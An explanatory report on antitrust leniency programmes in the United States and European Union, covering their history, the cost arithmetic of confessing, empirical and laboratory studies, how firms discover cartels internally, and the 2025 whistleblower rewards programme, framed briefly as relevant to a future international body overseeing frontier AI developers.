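# International cartels exposed by foreign firms seeking leniency abroad, and what they imply for an international AI body

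## Price-fixing cartels and the offer of leniency

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, rig bids or divide customers and markets. Since the late 1990s, the United States and the European Union have broken up several worldwide cartels, including ones in vitamins, memory chips and air freight. In many of these cases, a member of the cartel had confessed and handed over its documents and witnesses, and in return it escaped punishment altogether. Competition lawyers call this leniency. American officials used to call it amnesty, and the EU calls it immunity.

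Several of the firms that confessed did so to a foreign authority. A French, a Korean and a German company each admitted a secret agreement to the US Department of Justice, which could prosecute the company and seek prison for its managers. This seems odd, because much of the evidence was outside the United States, the other cartel members were keeping quiet, and a confession invited lawsuits from customers. The firms confessed partly because of what they stood to lose if someone else did so first. The wording of the leniency offer also mattered, and American officials got it wrong for fifteen years.

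The puzzle also matters for proposals to create an international body that would set rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, no such body with the power to check compliance exists, and any that did would need a way to learn what the companies preferred to hide.

### What a cartel does and why it stays secret

In an ordinary market, a customer who dislikes one supplier's price can go to another. Cartel members take that choice away by agreeing on a price, limiting how much each of them produces, or not competing for one another's customers. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the non-imposition or reduction of fines in cartel cases* (1996) lists the effects as higher prices, less choice, more expensive raw materials for the firms that buy from the cartel, and less pressure on its members to innovate.

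The members have to hide all this. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States under the Sherman Act of 1890 and has been a felony since 1974. EU law forbids it too, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, fines firms that do it. Customers who learned of the agreement would want their money back. So executives meet in hotel rooms and restaurants and put little on paper.

Prices alone rarely reveal a cartel, because competitors with similar costs who watch each other's price lists can arrive at the same price without speaking. A prosecutor has to show that they agreed, and the people who can testify to that are those who took part. An authority that already suspects a cartel still needs to know whose office to search. Bertus van Barlingen, a European Commission official, wrote in the Commission's *Competition Policy Newsletter* (2003) that the names, jobs and office locations of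 the participants at other firms were especially important evidence, and that leniency applicants sometimes forgot to supply them.

An insider can supply all of it. Since a conspiracy needs at least two parties, every cartel contains someone who could convict the rest.

### The American offer of 1978 and its repair in 1993

The Antitrust Division, the part of the US Department of Justice that prosecutes cartels, first offered leniency in 1978. *The U.S. Corporate Leniency Policy* (Klawiter, 2019) traces the idea to a leading defence lawyer who offered the Division substantial evidence of a cartel in a major industry. The Division knew nothing about the cartel, and it agreed not to prosecute the lawyer's client or the client's executives. John Shenefield, who then headed the Division, announced the new policy in April 1978 to a meeting of company lawyers, who laughed nervously when they realised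 he was serious.

Hardly anyone applied for leniency. The US government put the number of applications at about one a year in its note for the OECD's *Roundtable on challenges and co-ordination of leniency programmes* (2018), a meeting of competition authorities. The policy uncovered no international cartels or large domestic ones.

The government's diagnosis was that firms could not predict what would happen to them if they confessed. The Division had no written policy and promised only "serious consideration" to a firm that confessed before an investigation. A lawyer in 1985 would therefore have had to advise a client to confess to a felony while prosecutors could still charge the client. Leniency was unavailable once an investigation had begun, which was often when a company's lawyers first learned that they needed it.

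Anne Bingaman, the new head of the Division, changed the terms on 10 August 1993. Leniency became automatic for a firm that met the conditions and came forward before any investigation began. A firm that came forward later could still get leniency if it was the first to qualify and the Division did not yet have evidence likely to convict it. Employees who confessed along with their firm would also escape prosecution. In the press release, *Antitrust Chief Announces Two Policy Changes* (U.S. Department of Justice, 1993), Bingaman reasoned that giving company lawyers greater assurance should bring more companies forward.

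Employees had less protection than the government's later summaries suggest. Under the text of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Corporate Leniency Policy*, they were protected automatically only if their firm qualified for leniency before an investigation began. If the firm came forward later, the Antitrust Division would consider each employee as though that person had approached it alone. A manager whose company confessed after the first subpoena therefore had less assurance of leniency than the company did.

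Many prosecutors disliked the bargain because the first conspirator to talk would go free, however guilty it was. The Division persuaded them by arguing that these cartels would otherwise go undetected and that the insider's evidence would convict the remaining members.

Applications rose to about one a month by 2003, and by 2010 the rate was nearly twenty times that of the old policy. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from the new wording. Klawiter, who worked in the Division before becoming a defence lawyer, recalled that many colleagues at the defence bar saw little use for the policy while the statutory maximum fine for a company was $10 million. Then, in October 1996, the Division invoked a different sentencing law for the first time and obtained $100 million from Archer Daniels Midland, an American food-processing company. According to Klawiter, defence lawyers then began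 to bring in their clients. This is one practitioner's memory, but the big international confessions did come after 1996. If he is right, even a guaranteed pardon attracts few firms unless the penalties for conviction are large.

### What an applicant must do today

The Division next revised the policy in 2022, the first change since 1993 according to Price and Burnham (2022), in *Antitrust Division Updates Enhancing Accessibility*. The current conditions are in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors. A firm that comes forward before an investigation has to satisfy six:

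- The Division has not already heard about the cartel from another source.
- The firm reported the cartel promptly after discovering it.
- It confesses candidly and completely, and does so as a company. Separate confessions by individual employees do not count.
- It cooperates truthfully and fully throughout the investigation.
- It makes its best efforts to compensate victims, repair the harm and improve its compliance programme, the training and internal checks that should keep employees within the law.
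- It did not coerce anyone into the cartel and clearly was not its leader or originator.

To qualify for leniency in 1993, a firm had to act promptly to end its part in the cartel. Now it must promptly report the cartel to the Division, so a firm that leaves but waits to see whether anyone notices may lose its claim to leniency.

If a firm applies after an investigation has begun, the Division also considers whether leniency would be unfair to others, and it weighs the firm's role, criminal history and timing. In these cases, the Division has discretion over whether to protect the firm's employees.

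Only one firm per cartel can get leniency. Richard Powers, then the Division's deputy head for criminal matters, told a conference of cartel lawyers that in a number of investigations the second firm had come forward only days or hours after the first. Powers said in *A Matter of Trust* that this gap could be the difference between full leniency and fines in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Later firms can still reduce their fines by cooperating, but that doesn't spare them a conviction.

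Because speed matters so much, the Division lets a firm apply before it has all the facts. The firm's lawyer asks for a marker, a place in the queue that the Division holds while the firm gathers evidence. The lawyer must name the client, identify the product or industry, and report some sign of a criminal violation. Powers stressed that the firm doesn't have to be able to admit a crime at this stage, and that it can withdraw if the evidence shows no crime. While one firm holds the marker, no other firm can get one for the same conspiracy.

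The Division then issues a conditional letter, which grants leniency as long as the firm meets its obligations. It normally issues the final letter only after it has finished prosecuting everyone else, which can take years. Until then the firm must trust the Division, which by the time of Powers's speech had revoked only one conditional grant, that of the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen.

Individuals can apply for leniency themselves before an investigation begins, so a company that hesitates may be competing with its own employees, such as a sales manager, to apply first. Leniency covers the cartel offence but not every other crime that an internal inquiry may uncover. Victims can still sue, although a 2004 law reduces what a cooperative leniency applicant owes them.

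### The European offer

The Commission published its first leniency policy in July 1996, partly in response to the American results. A firm that revealed a cartel before an investigation could expect a cut of at least 75% in its fine, and possibly a total exemption. To qualify, it had to be the first to bring "decisive evidence", and it must not have instigated the cartel or played a "determining role" in it. The Commission ruled on these conditions only in its final decision, usually several years later, so a firm had to confess without knowing its reward. The American policy of 1978 had failed for much the same reason.

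The results were modest. According to the European Commission's newsletter, firms asked for favourable treatment in sixteen cases over six years. Most of them wanted a reduced fine after inspectors had already visited, and only three cases ended in a full exemption.

Stephan (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the 1996 Leniency Notice*, doubted that the European policy deserved much of the credit for the cases it produced. Of 20 cartel cases that the Commission had opened through leniency applications and decided by February 2005, 14 had an American counterpart that came earlier or at about the same time. Those 14 accounted for 74% of the fines. In the other six, only one firm had come forward while its cartel was still running. Stephan concluded that the policy had mostly uncovered cartels that had already failed. Because the Antitrust Division keeps applications secret, Stephan had to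 date the American cases largely by the first public fine. The order of events suggests that firms confessed in Europe mainly because they were already in trouble in the United States, but it does not prove that an American investigation prompted each confession.

In February 2002 the European Commission (2002) promised a total exemption to the first firm to submit evidence of a cartel that the Commission did not know about or could not yet prove. The evidence now had only to be enough to justify a surprise inspection, a lower standard than before. Firms received a conditional exemption in writing, normally about two weeks after they handed over the evidence, and even a ringleader could apply if it had not coerced others. More than twenty applications for full exemption arrived in the first year, most of them before the Commission had taken any investigative step. Van Barlingen, who reported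 the figure, was describing his own institution's programme, and an application does not prove that a cartel existed. But the increase was large and the Commission had gained no new power to punish, so the greater certainty for applicants seems to explain much of it.

The 2002 version had no formal marker. The European Commission's *Commission adopts revised Leniency Notice to reward companies that report cartels* (2006) describes the next revision, which added a marker and a procedure to protect the statements that firms make when they apply. Applicants had feared that American plaintiffs would obtain those statements and use them in damages suits. The 2006 rules still apply. The European Commission's current page, *Leniency*, lists full exemption for the first firm and fine reductions for those that follow with useful evidence: 30% to 50% for the next firm, 20% to 30% for the one after,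 and up to 20% for the rest.

The Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover, but it cannot fine or imprison individuals. François Arbault, another Commission official, complained in the same 2003 newsletter that this made deterrence harder, because the shareholders who pay the fines are not always the people who run the cartel, and they may struggle to control their managers.

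In the United States, a sales director who has been fixing prices may have a strong personal reason to want the company to be the first to confess, because its confession can keep the director out of prison. The Commission cannot offer this protection, so the same director may well prefer that nobody investigates.

The threat of prison can also discourage confession if leniency doesn't cover employees. Some EU member states punish individuals for cartels, and in the EU's note for the OECD roundtable (2018), the Commission warned that key employees might refuse to come forward, and their firms might hesitate to apply, unless a company's leniency also protected its staff.

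### Which firms confessed abroad

Five worldwide cartels show how these offers work in practice. The Antitrust Division does not name its leniency applicants, so outsiders learn about the American side of these cases mainly from the firms' own statements and later lawsuits.

The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to the Division in the vitamins case, as did the German airline Lufthansa in the air cargo case. Both were foreign to the American authority but not to the European one. Samsung, the South Korean electronics company that confessed over LCD panels, was foreign to both. The auto parts case involved dozens of cartels and several confessors, most of them Japanese. One of them, Sumitomo Electric, received leniency from the Commission over wire harnesses, the bundles of cable that carry power and signals around a car.

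The memory-chip case is different because Micron, the company that confessed, is American. It confessed to the US Antitrust Division and, abroad, only to the EU. Its confession in the United States is evidence that a subpoena and the threat of prosecution can lead a company to confess, but it is weak evidence about why a company would confess to a foreign government.

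## When confessing costs a firm less than silence

A firm that confesses to price-fixing escapes the fine, but it still has to compensate its customers, and it loses its future profits from the cartel. A firm that keeps quiet may never pay anything. Which choice costs less depends largely on how likely the firm thinks an authority is to catch the cartel anyway.

### What each choice costs

A rough calculation needs four quantities:

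- *p* is the chance that the authorities catch the cartel if the firm keeps quiet.
- *F* is the fine that the firm would then pay.
- *D* is what the firm's own customers lost by paying the cartel's price.
- *G* is the profit that the firm still expects to make from the cartel.

In the United States, the victims of a cartel can sue for three times their loss, which lawyers call treble damages. A silent firm whose cartel comes to light therefore pays *F* and 3*D*, and loses *G*. Since this happens only with probability *p*, the expected cost is:

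cost of silence = *p* × (*F* + 3*D* + *G*)

A firm that wins leniency pays no fine. It loses *G* because the cartel ends, and it owes its customers their actual loss but not three times that amount:

cost of confession = *D* + *G*

Suppose the fine would be $400 million, the customers lost $200 million, and the cartel would earn the firm another $150 million. Confessing would cost the firm $350 million, and staying silent would cost it $1,150 million if the cartel were discovered. Confession is cheaper once *p*, the chance of discovery, exceeds 350/1,150, or about 30%. If the firm puts that chance at 10%, silence costs $115 million on average, and the firm has no financial reason to confess. If the same firm, having done the same things, puts it at 60%, silence costs $690 million on average, almost twice as much as confessing.

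The Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA) lowers the damages owed by a firm that confesses. Under the act, which is in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, a leniency applicant owes only the plaintiffs' actual losses on its own sales. In return, it must help the plaintiffs by telling them everything relevant that it knows, handing over its documents wherever they are, and doing its best to get its employees to testify. A judge decides whether the help was satisfactory and must consider whether it was timely. Congress made these rules permanent in 2020.

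ACPERA also frees the applicant from joint and several liability, under which victims can collect the whole cartel's treble damages from any one member, which can't then make the others pay their share. Firms that stayed silent still face this liability, so 3*D* may understate their risk. If the firm in the example made a quarter of the cartel's sales, and the other members' customers lost money at the same rate, the total loss would be 800 and the treble damages 2,400. A firm that had to pay all of that would do better to confess at any *p* above about 12%. This is the worst case, and most of these suits end in settlements.

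Now suppose that the European Commission would fine the firm another 300, and that if either authority learns of the cartel, the other soon will too. If only the Antitrust Division grants leniency, confessing also brings the European fine, so it costs less than silence only if the chance of being caught is above about 45%. If both authorities grant leniency, that threshold falls to about 24%. A second authority therefore encourages confession if it also offers leniency, but discourages it if it only punishes.

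| Situation | Cost of confessing | Cost if the authorities catch a silent firm | Confession is cheaper when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 350 | 1,150 | 30% |
| Without ACPERA | 750 | 1,150 | 65% |
| Cartel already over (*G* = 0) | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| European fine added, leniency only in the US | 650 | 1,450 | 45% |
| European fine added, leniency from both | 350 | 1,450 | 24% |

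The calculation leaves out prison, which threatens a firm's executives but not its shareholders. It also assumes the firm is certain to get leniency. If a competitor already holds the marker, the firm can hope only for a smaller fine. Fines and damages may also come years later, after the manager who chose silence has retired.

Cooperation is expensive too. Tara Reinhart, a defence lawyer, warned in Competition Policy International's *25 Years of Leniency* (2019) that when a firm already under investigation for one cartel reports another, prosecutors may demand documents and interviews about every product a suspect employee handled. A firm in several cartels may also choose which to report. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows in a theoretical model that a firm may even profit from forming a cartel in a minor product and confessing to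 it, to protect a more valuable one.

A firm could also leave the cartel and tell nobody. Suppose *p* is 30% and leaving would halve it. The firm gives up 150 in future profit and keeps a 15% chance of losing 1,000, for an expected cost of 300, compared with 350 for confessing and 345 for carrying on. The Antitrust Division's rule that firms must report promptly makes this option riskier.

### Whether lower damages brought more confessions

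By this arithmetic, ACPERA should have made a large difference. Without it, confession in the example costs 750 and makes sense only if the firm puts the chance of discovery above 65%. Yet the number of applications barely changed. *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 78 applications in the Division's records for the six fiscal years before the act and 81 for the six years after it.

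The kind of application did change, with successful reports of cartels unknown to the Division rising from 17 to 33. This fits the calculation, since a lower threshold should bring in firms that are not yet under investigation. But other countries were introducing leniency at the same time, and the Division's officials were unsure how much ACPERA had contributed.

GAO also interviewed 15 defence lawyers about 18 successful applications. Four of these came after the act, and in each case the lawyers said the lower damages had helped persuade the client but had mattered less than the threat of prison or a fine. The lawyers also ranked prison and fines first for the 14 earlier applications. The firms had all made their applications public, so we can learn little from these answers about firms that decided to stay silent.

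The benefit may also be less certain than the formula implies. John Taladay, another contributor to the Competition Policy International collection, argued that ACPERA does little before trial, when the parties settle most cases. The applicant has to negotiate with the plaintiffs without being sure that it owes only *D*, because a judge has not yet ruled that its cooperation was satisfactory.

Some firms did respond to the promise of lower damages. Of the 25 applications that arrived in the first full year after the act, 19 failed, and in 17 of those the Division found no crime. Its officials thought firms had rushed to report borderline conduct in case it qualified for leniency.

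### Why the other members matter

An authority acting alone may have little chance of finding a cartel. But any of the firm's partners could also confess. Let *a* be the chance that the authority finds the cartel without help, and *q* the chance that at least one partner confesses first. The firm stays safe only if neither happens, so:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

If *a* is 10%, *p* passes the 30% threshold when *q* reaches about 23%. In a cartel of five firms, *q* reaches that level if the four partners decide independently and each has only a 6% chance of confessing.

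Each cartel member's decision to confess depends on whether it expects its partners to confess, and they are making the same calculation. If one firm looks nervous, the others have more reason to confess, which gives the nervous firm more reason too. A small change in the news can therefore take a cartel from complete silence to a rush of confessions. The leniency offer has this effect because only one firm can win full leniency. If every member could have it, each could safely wait for another to confess first.

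Economists cannot watch real cartel members decide whether to confess, so some have set up small cartels in the laboratory. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2012) found that leniency reduced the number of cartels but made those that remained more stable. Their 390 participants, in Stockholm and Rome, played in anonymous pairs, each acting as a firm that set a price between 0 and 12. Each player earned 100 points a round if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. A player who undercut a partner's 9 by charging 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20.

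Bigoni and colleagues compared four sets of rules in a game where two players formed a cartel by agreeing to discuss prices. Except where cartels were legal, the authority had a 10% chance each round of catching the cartel and fining each player 200 points. Players could also report the cartel, either secretly while setting their price or after seeing what their partner had charged. Under leniency, a player who reported alone paid no fine, and under the reward rule that player also received the partner's fine.

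| Result | Cartels legal | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a cartel | 96.1% | 58.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% |
| Share of those rounds in which a player reported it | – | 9.2% | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| Average price within cartels | 4.97 | 6.14 | 7.02 | 5.34 |
| Average price overall | 4.92 | 5.35 | 4.85 | 3.97 |

Cartels were less than half as common under leniency as under fines alone, even though the fine and the authority's 10% chance of catching a cartel were the same. The difference came from the risk that a partner would report it. With leniency, 70% of players who broke the price agreement reported the cartel at the same time, while almost none did with fines alone because they would have paid the full fine.

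*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, another experiment by the same economists, found that under leniency a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of finding them by itself and players risked the fine only if one of them reported the cartel.

Even with leniency, the average price was about the same as when cartels were legal, because the cartels that survived charged more. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that players kept to their agreements because they had learned that cheating and reporting led to a long price war. Only the reward brought prices down significantly. The players were playing for about €25 each and had no lawyers or board to consult, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often real firms would confess. The experiment is better evidence that distrust can deter a cartel when the authority itself poses little threat.

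### What the record of real cases shows

Harrington and Chang (2009) point out in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover. If discoveries rise after a leniency policy begins, the authority may be catching a larger share of cartels, or there may be more cartels to catch.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of discoveries to address the problem. If an authority catches 10 of 100 cartels a year and leniency doubles its success rate, discoveries jump to 20. If they later return to 10 while the success rate stays doubled, only about 50 cartels can be left. Miller built a model of this kind and tested it on every US cartel indictment and information report over a 20-year period that included the 1993 reform. The results were consistent with both better detection and fewer cartels. According to *The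 EU leniency programme and recidivism* (2014), discoveries rose around the time of the reform and then fell back to their previous level.

This evidence is indirect, because discoveries would also fall back if leniency had cleared a backlog of old cases and the remaining cartels had learned to hide better. The much larger American fines after 1996 may also have deterred some firms.

The European result was weaker. *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (Brenner 2009) examined 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003 and found that the 1996 policy shortened investigations by about a year and a half, but found no sign that it made cartels less stable. If the policy had been breaking up the weakest cartels, the cartels that the Commission caught soon afterwards should have been unusually long-lived, and they were not. Nearly all of this period came before the Commission offered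 better leniency terms in 2002.

Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, used later data on 127 cartels that the Commission punished between 1996 and 2014. Zhou found that the race for leniency, as prosecutors often describe it, was usually slow. Of 338 applications, 54% came after the Commission had opened an investigation. The average gap between successive applications in the same cartel was 32 weeks, and the median was 16. These figures include firms that applied third or fourth and had much less to gain from hurrying, so they don't rule out close races to apply first, such as those Powers described in the United States.

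Zhou also cites an estimate that 80–90% of American applications arrive after an investigation has begun. The share appears lower in GAO's counts for 2005 to 2010, when at least 33 of the 81 applications concerned cartels that the Division had not heard of. At most 59% could therefore have come after an investigation began.

Inspections prompted confessions, but mostly about other products. When the Commission raided a cartel, the rate of leniency applications did not change within that cartel but rose in other markets where one of its members was also fixing prices. Among the applications from cartels with overlapping members, 44% came within six months of a raid on a related cartel. A likely reason is that the risk of being caught had risen in these other markets while full leniency was still available. In the raided market, another firm may already have taken it.

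### The objection that leniency catches dying cartels

Stephan's earlier work suggested that Europe's 1996 leniency policy had mostly uncovered cartels that had already failed. Stephan (2009) extended the count to April 2007 in *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* and reached the same conclusion. Of the eight cartels that the policy had exposed without an earlier or parallel American case, seven had collapsed before anyone confessed.

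The producers of carbonless copying paper, for example, gave up their cartel in September 1995 as demand shrank, and one of them, Sappi, reported it to the European Commission in January 1997. Chinese competitors had cut the citric acid cartel's market share from 70% to 52% in three years. The exception among the eight was the cartel in copper plumbing tubes, which a firm called Mueller reported while it was still running. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, studied 16 years of Commission decisions and also found that firms often applied for leniency long after their cartel had collapsed.

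The cost calculation predicts this. Once a cartel has failed, *G* is zero, which lowers the threshold for confessing in the example from 30% to 20%. The former partners are also competitors again, so a firm that confesses may gain from the fines the others pay. Stephan worried that leniency could even make cartels more attractive by giving firms a cheap way out when the profits end.

One reply is that the 1996 policy was a poor test because it promised applicants so little. Zhou found that a member had come forward before any investigation in only 24% of the cartels that the Commission detected under that policy. The share nearly tripled after the 2002 revision, which is good evidence that a firmer promise brings in more firms before an investigation. But the increase doesn't show that the cartels were still operating, because a cartel can end before the Commission learns of it. By April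 2007, Stephan could trace eight cases to the 2002 policy. Four were in chemicals, and all four of those cartels had ended shortly before a member reported them.

Exposing a cartel after it has ended is also useful, because its customers may otherwise never learn that they overpaid, and its members would keep the money. A firm considering joining a new cartel must also allow for the risk that a partner will confess years later, when that partner has nothing left to lose. Some firms may stay out for that reason, and counts of cases don't include the cartels they would have formed. The laboratory results suggest that this effect could be large, and Miller's results are consistent with it. Still, the European cases offer little evidence that leniency often breaks up cartels that are still very profitable. Most of the firms that confessed had already lost the profits or had reason to think that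 an authority was close to catching them.

If so, leniency depends on authorities being able to find cartels in other ways. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a paper for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) reports that leniency applications in OECD member countries fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta considers it too optimistic to conclude that deterrence has left fewer cartels to report, because some American and European studies suggest that the undetected share has stayed high. Lapenta's list of possible causes includes the spread of damages suits, which makes confession more expensive, and the authorities' own reliance on leniency. An authority that assigns its staff to processing confessions has fewer people looking for cartels, so firms that have not confessed have less to fear.

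## How a firm discovers its own cartel and decides to file

The people who decide for a firm can make this cost calculation only if they know about the cartel, and often they don't. Cartels are usually run by sales managers, who hide them from the company's lawyers as well as its customers. Corporate leniency requires the company itself to confess, so the board or the company's lawyers have to find out before the firm can apply.

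### How the board finds out

An internal audit can expose a cartel if the auditors know what to look for, such as a division that loses bids in a regular rotation. A new manager may learn of the cartel when a competitor calls to ask why the firm is charging less than the agreed price. Neither route is reliable, because the participants write little down and can stop meeting during an audit.

A merger gives outsiders a reason to examine a firm's conduct. Rhône-Poulenc was in the middle of one when it confessed to its part in the vitamin cartel. A smaller American case shows what can happen when a buyer learns of a cartel and is slow to act. In November 2020, EBLOCK, which runs online auctions of used cars, bought another auction platform whose employees were rigging bids with people at a third company. They gave that company access to other buyers' confidential bids, agreed on the most that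 either side would pay, and split the profits. Court filings indicate that EBLOCK became aware of the scheme, according to *Antitrust Division Awards First $1 Million Whistleblower Payout*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* recounts that EBLOCK took no immediate action and the bid-rigging went on until February 2022. An individual reported the scheme, and EBLOCK agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine.

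American policy encourages buyers to look for cartels at the firms they are acquiring before the deal closes. Under the U.S. Department of Justice manual, prosecutors presume that they will not charge the buyer over such a cartel, but only if the parties meet the leniency conditions, disclose the cartel before closing, and agree to suspend the merger review or delay closing. This deadline is awkward for buyers, who often get full access to the other firm's emails only once they own it.

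A worried employee may tell the company's lawyers or may decide that there is no point. *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era* (Krotoski and Sidhu, 2025) cites a survey by the accounting firm EY in which more than half of employees doubted that internal reports of misconduct would lead to action, and nearly half feared retaliation. Someone the company has dismissed has even less reason to report internally. In one bid-rigging case over US military contracts, a whistleblower went to court under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Three companies later pleaded guilty to a decade-long conspiracy and paid $82 million in criminal fines and $154 million in civil settlements.

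Customers can also alert the board to possible collusion by suing. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, customers allege that competing Atlantic City hotels set room prices through a shared software platform. A federal appeals court revived the case in July 2026, ruling only that the allegations were strong enough to proceed. Such a complaint may be wrong, but after reading it a company's lawyers could not easily claim that nobody had raised the possibility of collusion.

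The last route is a subpoena or a raid. Micron confessed to a cartel in memory chips after a subpoena about the same product. An investigation into a different product can also prompt a firm's lawyers to check its other markets. The European leniency applications that followed raids on related cartels suggest this happens.

### The duty to report promptly

On 4 April 2022, the Antitrust Division made prompt reporting a condition of leniency (Paul, Weiss 2022). Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, said that a company that discovers its crime and waits, hoping nobody notices, does not deserve leniency (quoted on JD Supra).

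The rule depends on what counts as discovery. Another JD Supra article quotes the Division's guidance, under which a firm has generally discovered a cartel when someone first informs its board, a compliance officer or a lawyer acting for it, so a sales director's knowledge doesn't count. A firm whose managers fixed prices for ten years can still report promptly if its lawyers found out last week. But the firm loses eligibility for leniency if its lawyers learn of possible illegal activity and choose not to look further.

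This definition protects companies from losing leniency because their own managers deceived them. But it gives those managers no reason to speak up, and another cartel member may apply for leniency while they stay silent.

### From suspicion to a marker

Once a company's lawyers suspect a cartel, they first have to stop anyone from destroying evidence. Krotoski and Sidhu, who both worked at the Antitrust Division before entering private practice, recommend immediately sending orders to preserve documents and starting a targeted search of emails. The lawyers should also decide which facts they need to confirm before contacting the Division. For urgent reports, Krotoski and Sidhu suggest a first review within 24 hours.

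The lawyers then interview the employees who may have taken part. In the United States, they normally begin by explaining that they represent the company, and that the company may pass on whatever the employee tells them. A manager may need a separate lawyer, because the company may want to confess while the manager would rather deny everything or apply for leniency alone.

Dismissing the manager can make things worse. The automatic protection for employees, which applies if the firm confesses before an investigation, covers *current* directors, officers and employees who cooperate. A fired manager may fall outside it, and the firm may need their testimony. The firm also cannot rely on a contract to keep its employees quiet. In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, imposed a $400,000 penalty on a company whose agreements required employees to notify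 it before responding to a government inquiry.

The inquiry may fail if implicated managers control it. They can decide which files the lawyers see and which people the lawyers interview, and they can warn their partners in other firms, who may then apply first. An independent inquiry can also fail if the company takes too long to act on it. In a May 2026 speech, Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal enforcement at the Antitrust Division, warned that a company could lose its chance of leniency while its general counsel was scheduling the next meeting.

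Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that Glad went further in a speech on 22 September 2026, urging companies to seek a marker at the first sign of wrongdoing, before they finish an internal investigation. The Division's written guidance already told firms to apply even if they were not certain that anyone had broken the law. Applying early makes sense for a firm that would probably confess anyway, because the marker holds its place while it investigates. But the advice will also lead some firms to start an expensive process over conduct that turns out to be legal, as many did in the first full year after ACPERA.

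The firm must also decide where to apply. An article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, advises them to work out which countries could punish the company or its executives, how much cooperation would cost in each, and what damages customers there could claim. They may have only days to do so, because another firm could apply first in any of these countries.

A cartel may also involve other crimes. At EBLOCK, for example, employees placed fake bids to push up prices. In March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single policy on self-reporting for all crimes except antitrust offences. According to Glad, a company can now use leniency for price-fixing and the new policy for a related fraud.

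### Keeping up contacts for the investigators

If a firm applies for leniency while the other cartel members are still meeting, the Division may want the firm's employees to keep taking part while investigators listen. Since 2018, its standard leniency letter has required employees to help with such covert work if asked.

ACC Docket describes what employees may have to do to help investigators. Federal agents can dictate an employee's messages to the other cartel members or take over the account. They often coach the employee to draw out incriminating statements, then sit alongside during a recorded phone call. For a meeting in the United States, the employee may have to wear a recording device, and an undercover agent may come along posing as a colleague. When the FBI recorded the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal-feed additive, some of the hotel staff at its meetings were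 agents.

An employee who refuses to cooperate can lose protection from prosecution. The firm probably keeps its leniency if only a few employees refuse, but it could lose it if they all refuse and the firm has not tried to persuade them.

One danger for a foreign company is that recording a call may be a crime in the country where the other person is speaking. Investigators can reduce this risk by recording only calls the other person makes to the United States. The employee who records the calls may also never find another job in the industry. ACC Docket still considers the obligation to record a poor reason to reject leniency, since that employee might otherwise go to prison.

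Leaving the cartel openly before applying would avoid most of this, but it could alert the other members, and one of them might then apply first. The Division might also conclude that the firm had deliberately spoiled the investigation. The Division no longer requires applicants to leave promptly, but another country's leniency rules may, so a firm that applies in several countries may need the authorities to agree on when it should leave.

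### When an employee reports first

The company's employees have been able to compete with it for leniency since 1994, when the Division introduced a separate policy for individuals. The policy protects a person who confesses fully before the Division has heard of the cartel from anyone else. Like the policy for firms, it excludes ringleaders. The Division decides case by case whether to prosecute someone who comes forward too late to qualify.

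An employee whose part in the cartel nobody suspected had limited reason to confess. Confessing removed the risk of prosecution, but that risk might have seemed small, and confessing could end a career. In July 2025, the Division added a financial incentive, the Whistleblower Rewards Program, for people whose information leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million. It normally pays them between 15% and 30% of the money collected.

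The Division runs the programme with the US Postal Service, whose existing legal power to pay rewards made new legislation unnecessary. The crime therefore has to affect the mail, but this requirement is easy to meet. In the EBLOCK case, mailing documents such as car titles was enough.

King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former official who helped launch the program, explains how the rewards fit with leniency. An employee can seek both, but the conditions differ.

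| | Individual leniency | Whistleblower reward |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | No prosecution for the cartel offence | Normally 15% to 30% of the money collected |
| If the Division already knows about the cartel | Unavailable | Still available for information that is new to the Division |
| How many can benefit | One applicant per cartel, whether a person or a firm | Several people, sharing no more than 30% |
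| People who took part in the cartel | Eligible unless they led or originated it or coerced others | Eligible on the same terms |
| What else can close the route | The start of an investigation | A subpoena to the individual, and probably a marker for the employer |

The Division announced its first award on 29 January 2026: $1 million, or about 30% of the fine, to the person who had reported the bid-rigging at EBLOCK's subsidiary. Glad mentioned no other award in May. A $400 million fine, as in the earlier example, would normally bring the whistleblower between $60 million and $120 million.

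Glad argues that rewards make companies apply for leniency sooner. In *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote*, a speech published in March 2026, he told defence lawyers that a company that deliberates for weeks now risks its own staff reporting first. He added in May that when competitors coordinate through pricing software, the potential witnesses include the engineers who built it and the people who sold it.

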